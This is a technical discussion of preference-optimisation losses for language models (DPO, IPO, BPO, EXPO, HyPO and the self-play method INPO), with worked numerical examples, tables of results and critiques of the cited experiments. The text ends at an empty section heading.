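Whether a loss recovers p made little visible difference in the experiments of Tang and colleagues. They trained summarisation models with all six losses, including the hinge loss, and compared the policies in pairs, using a language model as judge. At β = 0.1, every win rate was between 46 and 53 per cent. The choice of β mattered more. Near the reference policy, a smooth loss acts like the squared loss with β multiplied by |f''(0)/f'(0)|, which is one half for the logistic loss. Because β = 2τ in IPO, DPO at strength τ starts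 out like IPO at strength τ/4. This factor of four roughly explains the margins of 1.39 and 0.30 for the two summaries at equal τ.

### One policy for all pairs

The table treats each pair's margin as independent. A policy's margins must be additive, meaning that the margin of A over C equals the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. With three or more responses, the losses can therefore reach the table's values on all pairs together only if the preferences are compatible with this constraint. For DPO, they are compatible exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. The optimal margins then make every KL term zero, and the pair distribution doesn't affect the target as long as the pairs connect all the responses.

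Without Bradley–Terry, DPO has to compromise. Suppose y and y' are independent draws from μ. Setting the derivative of the expected loss with respect to each response's log-ratio to zero gives

E_{y'∼μ} σ(τh(y,y')) = p(y≻μ)

At the minimum, the win rate implied by the policy's margins equals the true win rate for every response. IPO also uses the data only through win rates, but it sets margins proportional to their differences, while DPO passes the margins through the logistic function first. In the earlier example of responses A, B and C, with uniform μ and τ = 1, the fits are:

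| Pair | True p | p implied by DPO | DPO margin | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| B–C | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| A–C | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

DPO is off by 0.13 on each preference probability. Starting from a uniform reference policy, it assigns probabilities of 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20 to A, B and C, while IPO assigns 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30.

If μ instead puts 0.8 on C and 0.1 on each of the others, DPO ranks B above A, as IPO does, even with a strictly proper loss and unlimited labels. Its implied probability that A beats B drops to 0.48, although the true probability is still 0.8. Tang and colleagues guarantee the correct sign of the preference only for models that score each pair freely. They only conjecture that the guarantee carries over in part to models that give each response one score.

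The reversal follows from the win-rate condition. The left side of that condition increases with the log-ratio of y, so under independent draws from μ a response with a higher win rate always gets a higher log-ratio. DPO and IPO therefore produce the same ordering of log-ratios and differ only in the size of the gaps between them.

A simulation by Azar and colleagues seems to contradict this. Of four responses, y₄ beats each of the others with probability 0.75, while y₁ beats y₂ with probability 0.99 but beats y₃ and y₄ with probability only 0.25. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, IPO favoured y₄ and DPO favoured y₁. Azar and colleagues attributed this difference to the 0.99 preference probability. With uniformly drawn pairs, however, y₄ has a win rate of 0.69 and y₁ only 0.50, so the expected DPO loss is also lowest at a policy that favours y₄. The reported difference must have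 another cause, perhaps uneven sampling of pairs or incomplete training.

IPO's target depends on μ even when Bradley–Terry holds. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, the probabilities are 0.8 for y over y', 0.8 for y' over y'' and 16/17 for y over y''. At τ = 1, DPO's margin between y and y' is 1.39 for every μ that covers the three responses. IPO's margin is 0.25 under uniform μ and 0.17 when μ puts 0.8 on y'' and 0.1 on each of the others. In this case, changing μ changes the distances between the three responses but not their order.

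| | Bradley–Terry holds | Bradley–Terry fails |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's target | Reward differences; unaffected by the pair distribution | Best logistic fit; depends on the pair distribution |
| IPO's target | Win-rate differences; depends on μ with three or more responses | Win-rate differences; depends on μ with three or more responses |

Azar and colleagues prove that even when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF with the reward that best fits the same pairs under the logistic loss, provided that a finite best fit exists. Both methods therefore make the same compromise between preferences that no single reward can fit exactly, and that compromise depends on the pairs used.

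### Labels inside a non-linear target

DPO fits log-odds without computing the log-odds of a label. Regressing τh directly on log[p/(1 − p)] by squared error, with the label in place of p, doesn't work because the log-odds of 1 and 0 are plus and minus infinity.

Softening the labels to 0.9 and 0.1 makes the numbers finite but leaves them wrong. Each softened label has log-odds of 2.20 or −2.20, so the average is 2.20 × (2p − 1), a straight line where the target is a curve:

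| True p | Average log-odds of softened labels | Log-odds of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.90 | 1.76 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 2.15 | 4.60 |

The regression slightly exaggerates weak preferences and badly understates strong ones. Changing 0.9 to another value only changes the slope of the line. For any function g of a single label, the average is p g(1) + (1 − p) g(0), which is linear in p. With n independent labels for a pair, the average of any function of them is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The log-odds function is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of labels gives an unbiased estimate of it.

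This is a second reason for IPO to use the identity as Ψ. A sampled label is an unbiased estimate of p, but applying a nonlinear Ψ to the label does not generally give an unbiased estimate of Ψ(p).

Majority voting also makes the label probability a nonlinear function of each judge's preference probability, though less obviously. Suppose the dataset stores only the majority verdict of three judges for each pair. If each judge independently prefers y with probability 0.6, the majority prefers it with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. Training on these verdicts with DPO raises the margin for that pair from 0.41/τ to 0.61/τ, an increase of about 50%. With five judges, the majority's probability is 0.683, and it approaches 1 as the panel grows.

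Majority voting can also destroy a Bradley–Terry structure. In the example with probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 16/17, the majority-of-three probabilities have log-odds of 2.15, 2.15 and 4.60. The first two sum to 4.31 rather than 4.60, so no set of rewards fits any more, and DPO's target starts to depend on the pair distribution. The majority labels are biased as labels for individual judges, but unbiased if the developer wants to model the decisions of three-person panels.

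Storing the average of the three votes avoids the problem. Its mean is still 0.6, so the Bregman identity applies unchanged, and its variance falls from 0.24 to 0.08. Under the log loss, using the average vote is the same as averaging the losses on the three votes.

### Bregman preference optimisation and EXPO

Some recent methods have targets that look non-linear. One is Bregman preference optimisation (BPO), introduced in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025). It fits the ratio R = exp(−τh(y_w,y_l)) to the odds that the recorded loser would beat the recorded winner. If p = 0.8 and y is the recorded winner, these odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. BPO measures the error with a Bregman divergence on ratios, which can be defined by any strictly convex φ.

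A single label has odds of zero or infinity, so direct substitution would fail here too. BPO avoids it by exploiting how often each record occurs. In the divergence, the unknown odds (1 − p)/p multiply φ'(R), and a record with y as winner occurs with probability p. The product is (1 − p)φ'(R), and 1 − p is the probability of a record in which y' won. The loss can therefore collect this term from those records, where the policy's ratio is the reciprocal. The sampled loss per record is

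φ'(R)R − φ(R) − φ'(1/R)

and its average differs from the divergence by a constant, as Kim and colleagues state in their Theorem 3. Since this average is lowest at the true odds for every p strictly between 0 and 1, each BPO loss is also a strictly proper loss for p. One choice of φ gives DPO's loss exactly.

All these losses have the same target as DPO when the policy can represent it. Kim and colleagues argue that the choice between them still matters because model capacity is limited and optimisation is imperfect. The function φ changes how strongly each record influences the policy. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue data, they report that GPT-4 judged DPO's responses better than the dataset's preferred responses 48.5 per cent of the time. The BPO variants ranged from 48.5 to 57.0 per cent. Equality of expected losses holds for all the variants, so it cannot predict these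 differences.

Hu and colleagues depart from DPO's target. Their method, EXPO (explicit preference optimisation), works with u(y,y') = π(y)/(π(y) + π(y')), a preference probability computed from the policy alone, and u_ref, the same quantity for π_ref. The regression version fits u by squared error to a weighted average,

λu_ref + (1 − λ)p, with λ between 0 and 1

and replaces p by 1 for the recorded winner. Hu and colleagues claim that this gives unbiased estimates of the gradient even though p is unknown. The claim is correct. The target is linear in p, so the squared-error identity applies, and the two expected losses differ by (1 − λ)²p(1 − p). Their proof expands both squares for a fixed pair and leaves this constant unspecified. It needs neither Bradley–Terry nor a particular pair distribution.

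A second version of EXPO combines the log loss on u with a penalty KL(π_ref‖π). Responses drawn from π_ref are enough to estimate the penalty, and the log loss decomposes in the same way as DPO's loss, so the gradient estimates are again unbiased.

EXPO differs from DPO and IPO in its target policy. Suppose π_ref already produces the short summary four times as often as the long one, in line with p = 0.8. With τ = 1, DPO multiplies this ratio by four again, to 16 to 1, and IPO raises it to about 5.4 to 1. EXPO's target stays at 4 to 1 for every λ. In a test with three responses and almost no regularisation, Hu and colleagues found that EXPO converged to the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 that had generated the preferences, while DPO and IPO put nearly all the probability on the most preferred response. Each method was approaching its own target, so the result is not evidence that DPO or IPO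 is biased.

Hu and colleagues also consider a hybrid that keeps IPO's squared error on log-ratios but targets a weighted average of the reference policy's log-ratio and the log-odds of p. They conclude that sampled labels can no longer replace p, citing Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a curved function generally differs from the function of the average. The label would have to go inside the log-odds, and no number of votes per pair fixed in advance would remove the bias.

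## Training on one label per pair: what IPO and DPO do with small samples

The equalities for IPO and DPO hold on average over the labels judges might have given. A preference dataset usually has only one label per pair, and training fits the policy to that label. So even if the loss is unbiased, the average of the trained policies can be far from the intended policy.

Take the two summaries again, with p = 0.8 for the short one, a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1. IPO's intended margin is 0.3/0.1 = 3, which gives the short summary a probability of σ(3) = 0.953. If the data hold a single comparison, the practical loss is (h(y_w,y_l) − 5)². A policy that can set the margin freely reaches +5 when the judge picks the short summary and −5 when the judge picks the long one. On average over judges, the margin is correct:

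0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3

The short summary's probability is 0.9933 in the first case and 0.0067 in the second, so its average is too low:

0.8 × 0.9933 + 0.2 × 0.0067 = 0.796

IPO's fitted margin is a linear function of the label, so its average is correct. The probability is a curved function of the margin, and the curve is almost flat at 5 and −5. Each trained policy therefore nearly reproduces its one judge's label, and the average probability is close to 0.8. Across 1,000 separate prompts like this one, IPO would give the worse summary a probability above 99 per cent about 200 times.

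DPO's loss on the same label, −log σ(τh), keeps falling as the winner's margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it at any τ. With several labels for the pair, DPO has a finite optimum only if at least one judge disagrees with the others. More labels help both methods, though slowly:

| Labels for the pair | Standard deviation of IPO's margin | Average probability of the short summary under IPO | Chance that DPO has no finite optimum |
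|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.796 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.864 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.929 | 0.03 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.953 | 0 |

### What the bounded margin is worth

We measure the harm from these errors with IPO's objective, which is the win rate against μ minus τ times the divergence from π_ref. The table gives the average value of this objective after training on one label. For DPO, we use the limiting policy, which puts all probability on the response the judge chose.

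| Policy | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| IPO, one label | 0.523 | 0.492 |
| DPO in the limit, one label | 0.521 | −0.103 |
| Best possible | 0.586 | 0.511 |

At τ = 0.1, IPO and DPO score almost the same, because IPO's margin of 5 already makes the policy nearly deterministic. IPO's bound on the margin matters at τ = 1, where the penalty for leaving the reference policy is large and DPO incurs all of it.

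The IPO figure for τ = 1 is more surprising. The fitted margins are now 0.5 and −0.5, and the average probability of the short summary is 0.573, almost exactly the intended 0.574. Yet the average objective is lower than it would be without training. For small margins the divergence is roughly h²/8, so noise in the margin increases the average divergence and lowers the objective, even when the mean margin is right. A second label for the pair is enough to raise the average objective to 0.501.

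In practice DPO's margin stays finite because training stops. The derivative of the loss with respect to τh is −σ(−τh), which is only −0.0067 when τh is 5, so the final margin depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on τ. Azar and colleagues suggest that the older RLHF method is less affected by unanimous labels because its reward model underfits them. The ideal rewards would be infinite, but regularisation keeps the reward model's scores moderate. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

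### Where the averaging comes from

A dataset with one label per pair can still contain many labels about the same question if the model treats different prompts alike. Suppose 100 prompts each come with one plain and one detailed summary, and for each prompt four judges in five prefer the plain one. A model with a free margin for each prompt fits every label separately and ends with 100 margins of 5 or −5, whereas a model with a single adjustable preference for plainness has to use the same margin throughout. Minimising squared error sets this shared margin to ten times the amount by which the plain summaries' share of wins exceeds one half. Its mean is still 3, but its standard deviation is only 0.4.

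Both models minimise the same sampled loss on the same labels. Sharing also helps DPO because the pooled labels almost certainly include both outcomes, so DPO's margin settles near (log 4)/0.1, or 13.9.

Sharing one margin across prompts can also mislead. If readers prefer plain summaries with probability 0.8 for half of the prompts and detailed ones with probability 0.8 for the rest, the shared margin settles near zero, which is wrong for every prompt. A language model lies somewhere between sharing one margin and fitting each pair separately. It has enough parameters to memorise many individual verdicts, especially over repeated passes, but what it learns from one prompt also changes its responses to others. The equality of expected losses does not determine the balance between these two effects.

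### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO and DPO on bandit problems, which have no prompt and only a few possible actions. Their first policies had three adjustable logits, one for each of the actions y_a, y_b and y_c. They trained on a fixed list of comparisons for 18,000 steps, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.01. Each mini-batch held nine comparisons drawn uniformly with replacement, and they repeated every setting with ten random seeds.

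The dataset D1 contains each pair once: y_a beat y_b, y_b beat y_c, and y_a beat y_c. DPO converged to choosing y_a every time, at every τ tested. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as τ increased. In its exact solution for D1, the log-ratios of y_a, y_b and y_c are spaced 1/(3τ) apart. With a uniform reference policy, this gives the three actions probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at τ = 1, and 0.964, 0.034 and 0.001 at τ = 0.1, so IPO also becomes nearly greedy when regularisation is weak.

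Three labels can also form a cycle, in which y_a beats y_b, y_b beats y_c and y_c beats y_a. Azar and colleagues list this dataset as D2 but concentrate on D1. On D2 the labels' effects cancel, and both losses are lowest at the reference policy. DPO's collapse on D1 therefore depends on the pattern of wins. Its loss has no finite minimiser whenever one group of actions won every recorded comparison against the rest. With three actions and fair-coin labels, this happens in six of the eight equally likely outcomes.

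A further dataset, D3, is meant to show that DPO eliminates an action that has never won. As printed, it contains only two records, y_a beating y_b and y_b beating y_a. The action y_c appears in neither, so neither loss has any gradient with respect to its logit, and both losses are lowest when y_a and y_b keep their reference ratio. Yet Azar and colleagues report that DPO ignored the reference policy while IPO lowered the probability of the unobserved action gradually, depending on τ. Their description would fit a dataset with one more record, in which y_a beats y_c. DPO would then drive the probability of y_c to zero, while IPO would give it a probability of 0.23 at τ = 1 and 0.003 at τ = 0.1. The general point about rare actions is sound for actions that appear in the data and lose.

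The last experiment is the simulation from the previous section in which IPO chose y₄ and DPO chose y₁ from four responses. Responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ form a cycle, since y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁. Noisy labels alone would not explain the disagreement, because both losses rank the responses by total wins when every pair has the same number of labels and DPO has a finite optimum.

Experiments of this size can confirm which policy a loss leads to when the optimiser gets close to the minimum and each logit can vary independently. The narrow confidence intervals that Azar and colleagues report for the three-action runs reflect little more than that, because the seeds changed the course of optimisation but not the labels in D1. The intervals therefore exclude the variation between judges that makes one label unreliable. A bandit without prompts also can't show how much a language model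 gains from sharing information between prompts.

### Responses that the data never compare

Extra labels on the same pairs do not help with responses that appear in no comparison. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that, when such responses exist, an IPO policy can be infinitely far from the reference policy even if it minimises the expected loss exactly.

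Their example is like Azar and colleagues' earlier one with three responses, except that π_ref, like μ, never produces y₃. The loss again fixes only the ratio of π(y₁) to π(y₂), so a policy that gives y₃ half of its probability can still have the lowest possible loss. Its divergence from π_ref contains the term 0.5 log(0.5/0), which is infinite, so the regularised objective is minus infinity. (The proof uses p/τ as the log of the ratio where Azar and colleagues' formula gives (p − 1/2)/τ, but any finite ratio leads to the same conclusion.)

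Song and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO, which holds even if the rewards implied by its policy are accurate on responses drawn from π_ref. Conversely, they prove that if no policy can make any response more than C times as probable as π_ref does, DPO falls short of the best objective by at most order C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implied rewards.

A reference language model gives every finite text some positive probability, so a policy's divergence from it need not be infinite, but it can be very large. If the tokens of a 100-token response have an average log-probability of −2 under the reference model, the whole response has a probability of e^(−200). A policy that moves half of its probability onto that response has a divergence of about 99. At τ = 0.1 the penalty is 9.9, while the win rate cannot exceed 1. IPO's loss contains no such penalty if the response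 never appears in the data.

Reinforcement learning avoids this failure because it draws responses from the policy in training and penalises whatever that policy produces. When the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, Song and colleagues show that the divergence of the resulting policy is at most 2R/τ. Their hybrid method, HyPO, adds the same penalty to DPO. It samples fresh responses but needs no labels for them. On Reddit summarisation, with three seeds for each setting, they found:

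| Model | Method | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | Divergence from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

With training of the larger model extended to five passes over the data, HyPO again stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did. HyPO's sampling made training slower, at four to five hours compared with one to two for DPO. Song and colleagues did not test a hybrid of IPO, but IPO's loss also lacks HyPO's penalty.

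Generalisation can make up for some of the missing comparisons. In one simulation, Song and colleagues described each of 100 responses by 16 numerical features and labelled 10,000 pairs drawn from the first 50. The best response was among the other 50, but DPO correctly raised its probability because the features linked it to responses in the data. When they removed the features and used 500 unrelated responses, half of which appeared in the data, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the data contained no evidence about whether those responses were good.

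### Summing or averaging token log-probabilities

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the margin defined at the start uses these sums. Some training code divides each sum by the number of tokens, which changes what a given τ means.

With sums and τ = 0.1, IPO's target for the winner is a margin of 5 over the whole response. With averages, the target is 5 per token. For two responses of L tokens each, the averaged loss is

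(h/L − 1/(2τ))² = (h − L/(2τ))²/L²

Dividing the total margin h by the response length L gives the original IPO loss with τ divided by L, apart from an overall factor. For responses of 100 tokens, the target for the total margin rises from 5 to 500. DPO's effective τ also falls by a factor of L, since its loss becomes −log σ(τh/L).

If the lengths differ, no single change to τ restores the original loss. However, the averaged margin is still one response's score minus the other's, and the proof of Proposition 3 requires only this form and independent draws. The sampled loss therefore remains unbiased, up to a constant, for a regression on win-rate differences, but a different policy minimises it. Suppose the short summary has 20 tokens and the long one 60, with p = 0.8, a uniform reference policy and τ = 1. The usual IPO target gives the short summary a probability of 0.574. With averaged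 log-probabilities, the long summary's probability falls below one in ten million. Raising τ to 30 lowers the short summary's probability to 0.577.

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on bandits, which involve no tokens, and did not say whether to sum or average token log-probabilities. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) points out that the IPO code in Hugging Face's widely used training library averages them. Hugging Face reportedly had to correct its 2024 comparison of preference-training methods because of this issue. A published value of τ for IPO is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the log-probabilities were computed.

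The size of the target also affects which response is more probable under the trained model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO's loss on a pair can be zero while the winner remains less probable than the loser. This happens whenever the reference policy favours the loser by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability. Such gaps are common when log-probabilities are summed over tokens, because longer texts generally have lower probabilities. If the reference log-probabilities are −60 for a long winner and −20 for a short loser, a target of 5 (τ = 0.1) only narrows the gap from 40 to 35. A target of 50 (τ = 0.01) is enough to reverse the order.

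### IPO and DPO on language models

Grinsztajn and colleagues, who include Azar, also compared DPO and IPO directly. They used Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. A reward model ranked the two responses in each training pair and later scored the trained models' summaries. They trained for two passes over the data and chose the regularisation strength separately for each method:

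| Method | Best strength with sums | Best strength with averages |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 3 |
| IPO | 0.01 | 0.3 |

These values differ by a factor of 30, although the paper's text describes the change as tenfold. A factor of 30 follows from the algebra if summaries are about 30 tokens long. At strength 0.01, IPO's target for the total margin is 50. At strength 0.3 with averages, the target is 1.67 per token, which also comes to 50 over 30 tokens. The factor of ten between DPO and IPO within each column is broadly consistent with their different scales, since DPO at a given τ initially behaves like IPO at τ/4.

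At their best settings, DPO and IPO followed similar reward curves. The averaged versions improved more slowly, then reached higher rewards before settling at about the same level as the others. They also achieved higher rewards at a given summary length, excluding the last half-pass of training. By the end of the second pass, all four methods had begun to exploit the reward model, the averaged versions more so, and some summaries ended in long strings of punctuation.

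In this comparison, a reward model ranked the pairs, so every preference was effectively certain and a second label would have repeated the first. The experiment therefore tests only part of the case for IPO and does not show how the methods compare when one label in five goes against the majority. Azar and colleagues expected DPO to do worst with near-certain preferences, yet it did about as well as IPO. Early stopping and shared parameters probably explain much of this, as two passes took only about 1,200 steps. Tang and colleagues' comparison of six losses also gives little reason to expect the choice of loss alone to make a large difference.

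*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) keeps the DPO and IPO losses but updates the reference policy during training. The paper reports that response quality drops when a model moves too far from its reference during offline training, and that updating the reference reduces this problem. In IPO, replacing π_ref with the current policy resets every margin to zero, so a label that training has already fitted gets a new target another 1/(2τ) away. The total distance from the original model then depends on the number of updates as well as on τ.

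## INPO: pairs drawn from the policy being trained

IPO's target depends on μ, the fixed distribution that supplies the opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a μ that is mostly rock leads to a policy that is mostly paper, which loses to scissors. Zhang and colleagues remove the choice of μ by making the policy compete against itself. In each round of their method, Iterative Nash Policy Optimisation (INPO), the current policy generates pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and training on the labels produces the next policy.

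### The Nash policy

Self-play has a natural end point in a game between two policies:

J(π₁,π₂) = p(π₁≻π₂) − τ KL(π₁‖π_ref) + τ KL(π₂‖π_ref)

Here p(π₁≻π₂) is the chance that a response from π₁ beats one from π₂. The first player tries to raise J and the second tries to lower it, so each is rewarded for winning and penalised for moving away from π_ref. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. This game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π*, the Nash policy. Since J(π*,π*) = 1/2, no opponent can push J(π*,π) below 1/2. Therefore, when the divergence terms are negligible, π* wins at least half the time against every other policy.

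The Nash policy is its own best response, so the closed-form solution for a fixed opponent gives

log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] = p(y≻π*)/τ + constant

This is IPO's optimum with μ = π*. Changing the opponent can change how the policy ranks responses. For the earlier responses A, B and C, with p(A≻B) = 0.8, p(A≻C) = 0.6, p(B≻C) = 0.7, a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, IPO with uniform μ gives probabilities of 0.778, 0.147 and 0.075. The Nash policy gives 0.726, 0.079 and 0.195, which puts C above B even though B beats C 70% of the time. C ranks higher because the opponent now mostly produces A, and C beats A twice as often as B does.

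### The mirror-descent update

One could try to reach π* by making each policy the best response to the one before. Zhang and colleagues warn that this greedy scheme can jump far from the current policy and become unstable. They use online mirror descent, a standard method for repeated games, which adds a penalty η KL(π‖π_t) for moving away from the current policy π_t. The next policy is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ exp(p(y≻π_t)/η) · π_ref(y)^(τ/η) · π_t(y)^(1−τ/η)

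A larger η means smaller steps. At η = τ, the last factor disappears and the update is the greedy one. For any η, if an update leaves the policy unchanged, taking logarithms recovers the Nash condition above.

For A, B and C with τ = 0.1 and η = 0.3, the exact updates run as follows:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After round 1 | 0.492 | 0.282 | 0.226 |
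| After round 2 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.179 |
| After round 3 | 0.681 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Nash policy | 0.726 | 0.079 | 0.195 |

B stays ahead of C until A has become common enough for results against A to dominate.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the divergence of π_T from the Nash policy is at most 32C²/(τ²(T+1)), where C is at least 1, if η grows with the round number t as τ(t+2)/2. Their experiments ran for three rounds with η fixed at 0.005 and τ at a third of η. With τ this small, the bound exceeds two million after three updates, which is too loose to be useful for assessing the trained models.

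### Proposition 6

The update contains a win rate and an uncomputable normalising constant. As in IPO, comparing two responses cancels the constant. INPO's margin has two reference policies:

h_t(y,y') = log[π(y)/π(y')] − (τ/η) log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')] − (1 − τ/η) log[π_t(y)/π_t(y')]

It is a weighted average of the ordinary margin measured from π_ref and the one measured from π_t. Write w_t(y) for the win rate p(y≻π_t). At π_{t+1} the margin equals [w_t(y) − w_t(y')]/η for every pair, which suggests the regression-target loss

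L_t(π) = E_{y,y'∼π_t} ( h_t(y,y') − [w_t(y) − w_t(y')]/η )²

INPO trains instead on the judge's winner y_w and loser y_l:

S_t(π) = E_{y,y'∼π_t} ( h_t(y_w,y_l) − 1/(2η) )²

Proposition 6 states that L_t and S_t differ by a policy-independent constant. To prove it, collect everything in h_t that concerns y into one function,

u(y) = log π(y) − (τ/η) log π_ref(y) − (1 − τ/η) log π_t(y)

so that h_t(y,y') = u(y) − u(y'). Both conditions of IPO's proof now hold with π_t in place of μ: the margin is a difference of scores, and the two responses are independent draws from π_t, so the label for y averages to w_t(y). The same steps give both losses the cross-term

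−(2/η) E[(2w_t(y) − 1)u(y)]

The squared margins are also equal. Only the last terms differ, 1/(4η²) in S_t and 2 Var(w_t)/η² in L_t, and

S_t − L_t = [1/4 − 2 Var(w_t)]/η²

where the variance is over responses from π_t. The result is IPO's Proposition 3 with π_t as the opponent, a blend of π_ref and π_t as the reference, and η in place of τ. In the first round π_t is π_ref, and INPO is ordinary IPO on the reference model's own responses.

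The argument fails if either response is not sampled from π_t. If y' is a human-written answer, the label for y averages to a win rate against human writing. If the pairs are reused from last round, the labels average to win rates against π_{t−1}. The policy that generates the pairs must also stay frozen during the round. If the pairs came from π as it changed, Var(w_t) would change too, and the difference between the losses would contribute to the gradient.

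### Estimating the win rates instead

Two related methods, both described in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), put estimates of w_t(y) into the loss. SPPO (self-play preference optimisation) uses squared error to fit log[π(y)/π_t(y)] to a multiple of ŵ(y) − 1/2, where ŵ(y) is the average result of y against several sampled responses. DNO (direct Nash optimisation) uses a logistic loss with the soft label σ(w_t(y) − w_t(y')). The practical version of DNO instead uses DPO's loss with π_t as the reference.

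SPPO's target is linear in ŵ, so noise in an unbiased estimate changes the expected loss only by a constant. If ŵ includes a comparison of y with itself, scored 1/2, it is biased towards 1/2, with its expected deviation from 1/2 multiplied by (K − 1)/K for K responses. The 1/2 subtracted in the target also approximates the normalising constant, and extra comparisons cannot improve that approximation. DNO's soft label is a nonlinear function of the win rates, so noisy estimates bias it, but only slightly because the logistic function is nearly linear between −1 and 1.

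The larger problem is the number of judgements needed. Comparing every pair among eight responses to a prompt takes 28 judgements. Each response is then compared with only seven others, so the standard error of its win rate can still be as high as 0.19. Zhang and colleagues argue that INPO avoids both the large number of judgements and the damage from estimation errors, because it needs only binary labels.

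The second half of that argument is weaker than it looks. If we applied INPO's label loss to all 28 pairs and let u take any value for each response, least squares would set u(y) − ū, the deviation from the average, to [ŵ(y) − 1/2]/η, with ŵ computed from the same 28 verdicts. INPO therefore still estimates ŵ, but as part of the fit, and the noise remains. Its real advantage is that it can learn from pairs whose responses appear only once, provided the model generalises across similar responses.

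### Choosing which pairs to train on

Proposition 6 also requires that nobody selects among the pairs. In the A, B, C example with uniform μ and τ = 1, the fitted A–B margin is 0.167. Now suppose a developer compares A with B 80 per cent of the time and uses each of the other pairs 10 per cent of the time. The fit minimises

0.8(h(A,B) − 0.3)² + 0.1(h(B,C) − 0.2)² + 0.1(h(A,C) − 0.1)²

subject to h(A,B) + h(B,C) = h(A,C). The A–B margin rises to 0.276, and the B–C margin falls from 0.067 to 0.012. The policy's generating probabilities and the judges have not changed.

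With three responses, the new fit still corresponds to win rates, but the opponent is now a distribution that gives A and B probability 8/17 each and C probability 1/17. Independent draws from that distribution would produce the same proportions of pairs of different responses. With four or more responses, an arbitrary choice of pairs generally doesn't match any single opponent.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues select pairs more aggressively than this. They generate eight responses to each prompt and train on the best and the worst. When the judge is a reward model, these are the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. When it is a preference model, which compares two responses directly, a knockout tournament finds them in ten comparisons. An eleventh comparison sets the best response against the worst, and the pair is kept only if the best one wins. Proposition 6 does not cover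 either procedure, because the two responses are no longer independent draws and the pairs kept depend on the judge's verdicts.

The direction of the resulting error depends on the judge. Suppose a reward model always ranks A above B and B above C, and the policy produces each response a third of the time. The correct A–C margin is 0.67/η. Training on the best and worst of eight samples gives a margin of 0.51/η, since nearly every pair is A against C and the label's target is 0.5/η. The other margins shrink in the same proportion, as if η were about 30 per cent larger.

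A judge whose verdicts vary produces the opposite error. Suppose the short and long summaries are each generated half the time, the short one is preferred with probability p = 0.8, and every comparison is an independent draw. The correct margin is then 0.3/η. But because the tournament and the final check select which pairs survive, the short summary wins 99.6 per cent of the surviving mixed pairs, and the fitted margin is almost 0.5/η.

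Selected pairs may still train a model faster. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, calculate how one DPO step changes a model's expected score on an outside measure of quality. If different responses have nearly orthogonal gradients of similar size, the gain at the start of training is proportional to the difference between the two responses' scores, so pairs with a wide gap give the largest immediate improvement. This is a reason to choose the best and worst responses for faster improvement, but doing so does not restore the win-rate target.

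### INPO's results

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained a model based on LLaMA-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, for three rounds with new prompts in each. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers the model's answers to its own on 805 prompts, adjusted for length. Arena-Hard compares the model's answers to 500 technical questions with those of an older GPT-4.

| Method | Judge during training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
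|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

INPO's lead was smaller when training began from a version of LLaMA-3-8B that had already been trained on preferences. INPO scored 41.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 39.2 for SPPO and 35.4 for iterative DPO.

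With the reward model, INPO's gain over DPO cannot come from handling cyclic preferences, because ranking by a single score never produces a cycle. INPO differs from iterative DPO in its loss, its second reference policy and its step size, which Zhang and colleagues chose from five values. They report no experiment that changes only the loss, and none that replaces the labels with estimated win rates on the same pairs. Their one ablation sets τ to zero, which removes π_ref from the margin. With the preference model, this lowers the AlpacaEval score from 42.6 to 41.6 per cent and Arena-Hard from 37.8 to 36.5.

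### What happens over many rounds

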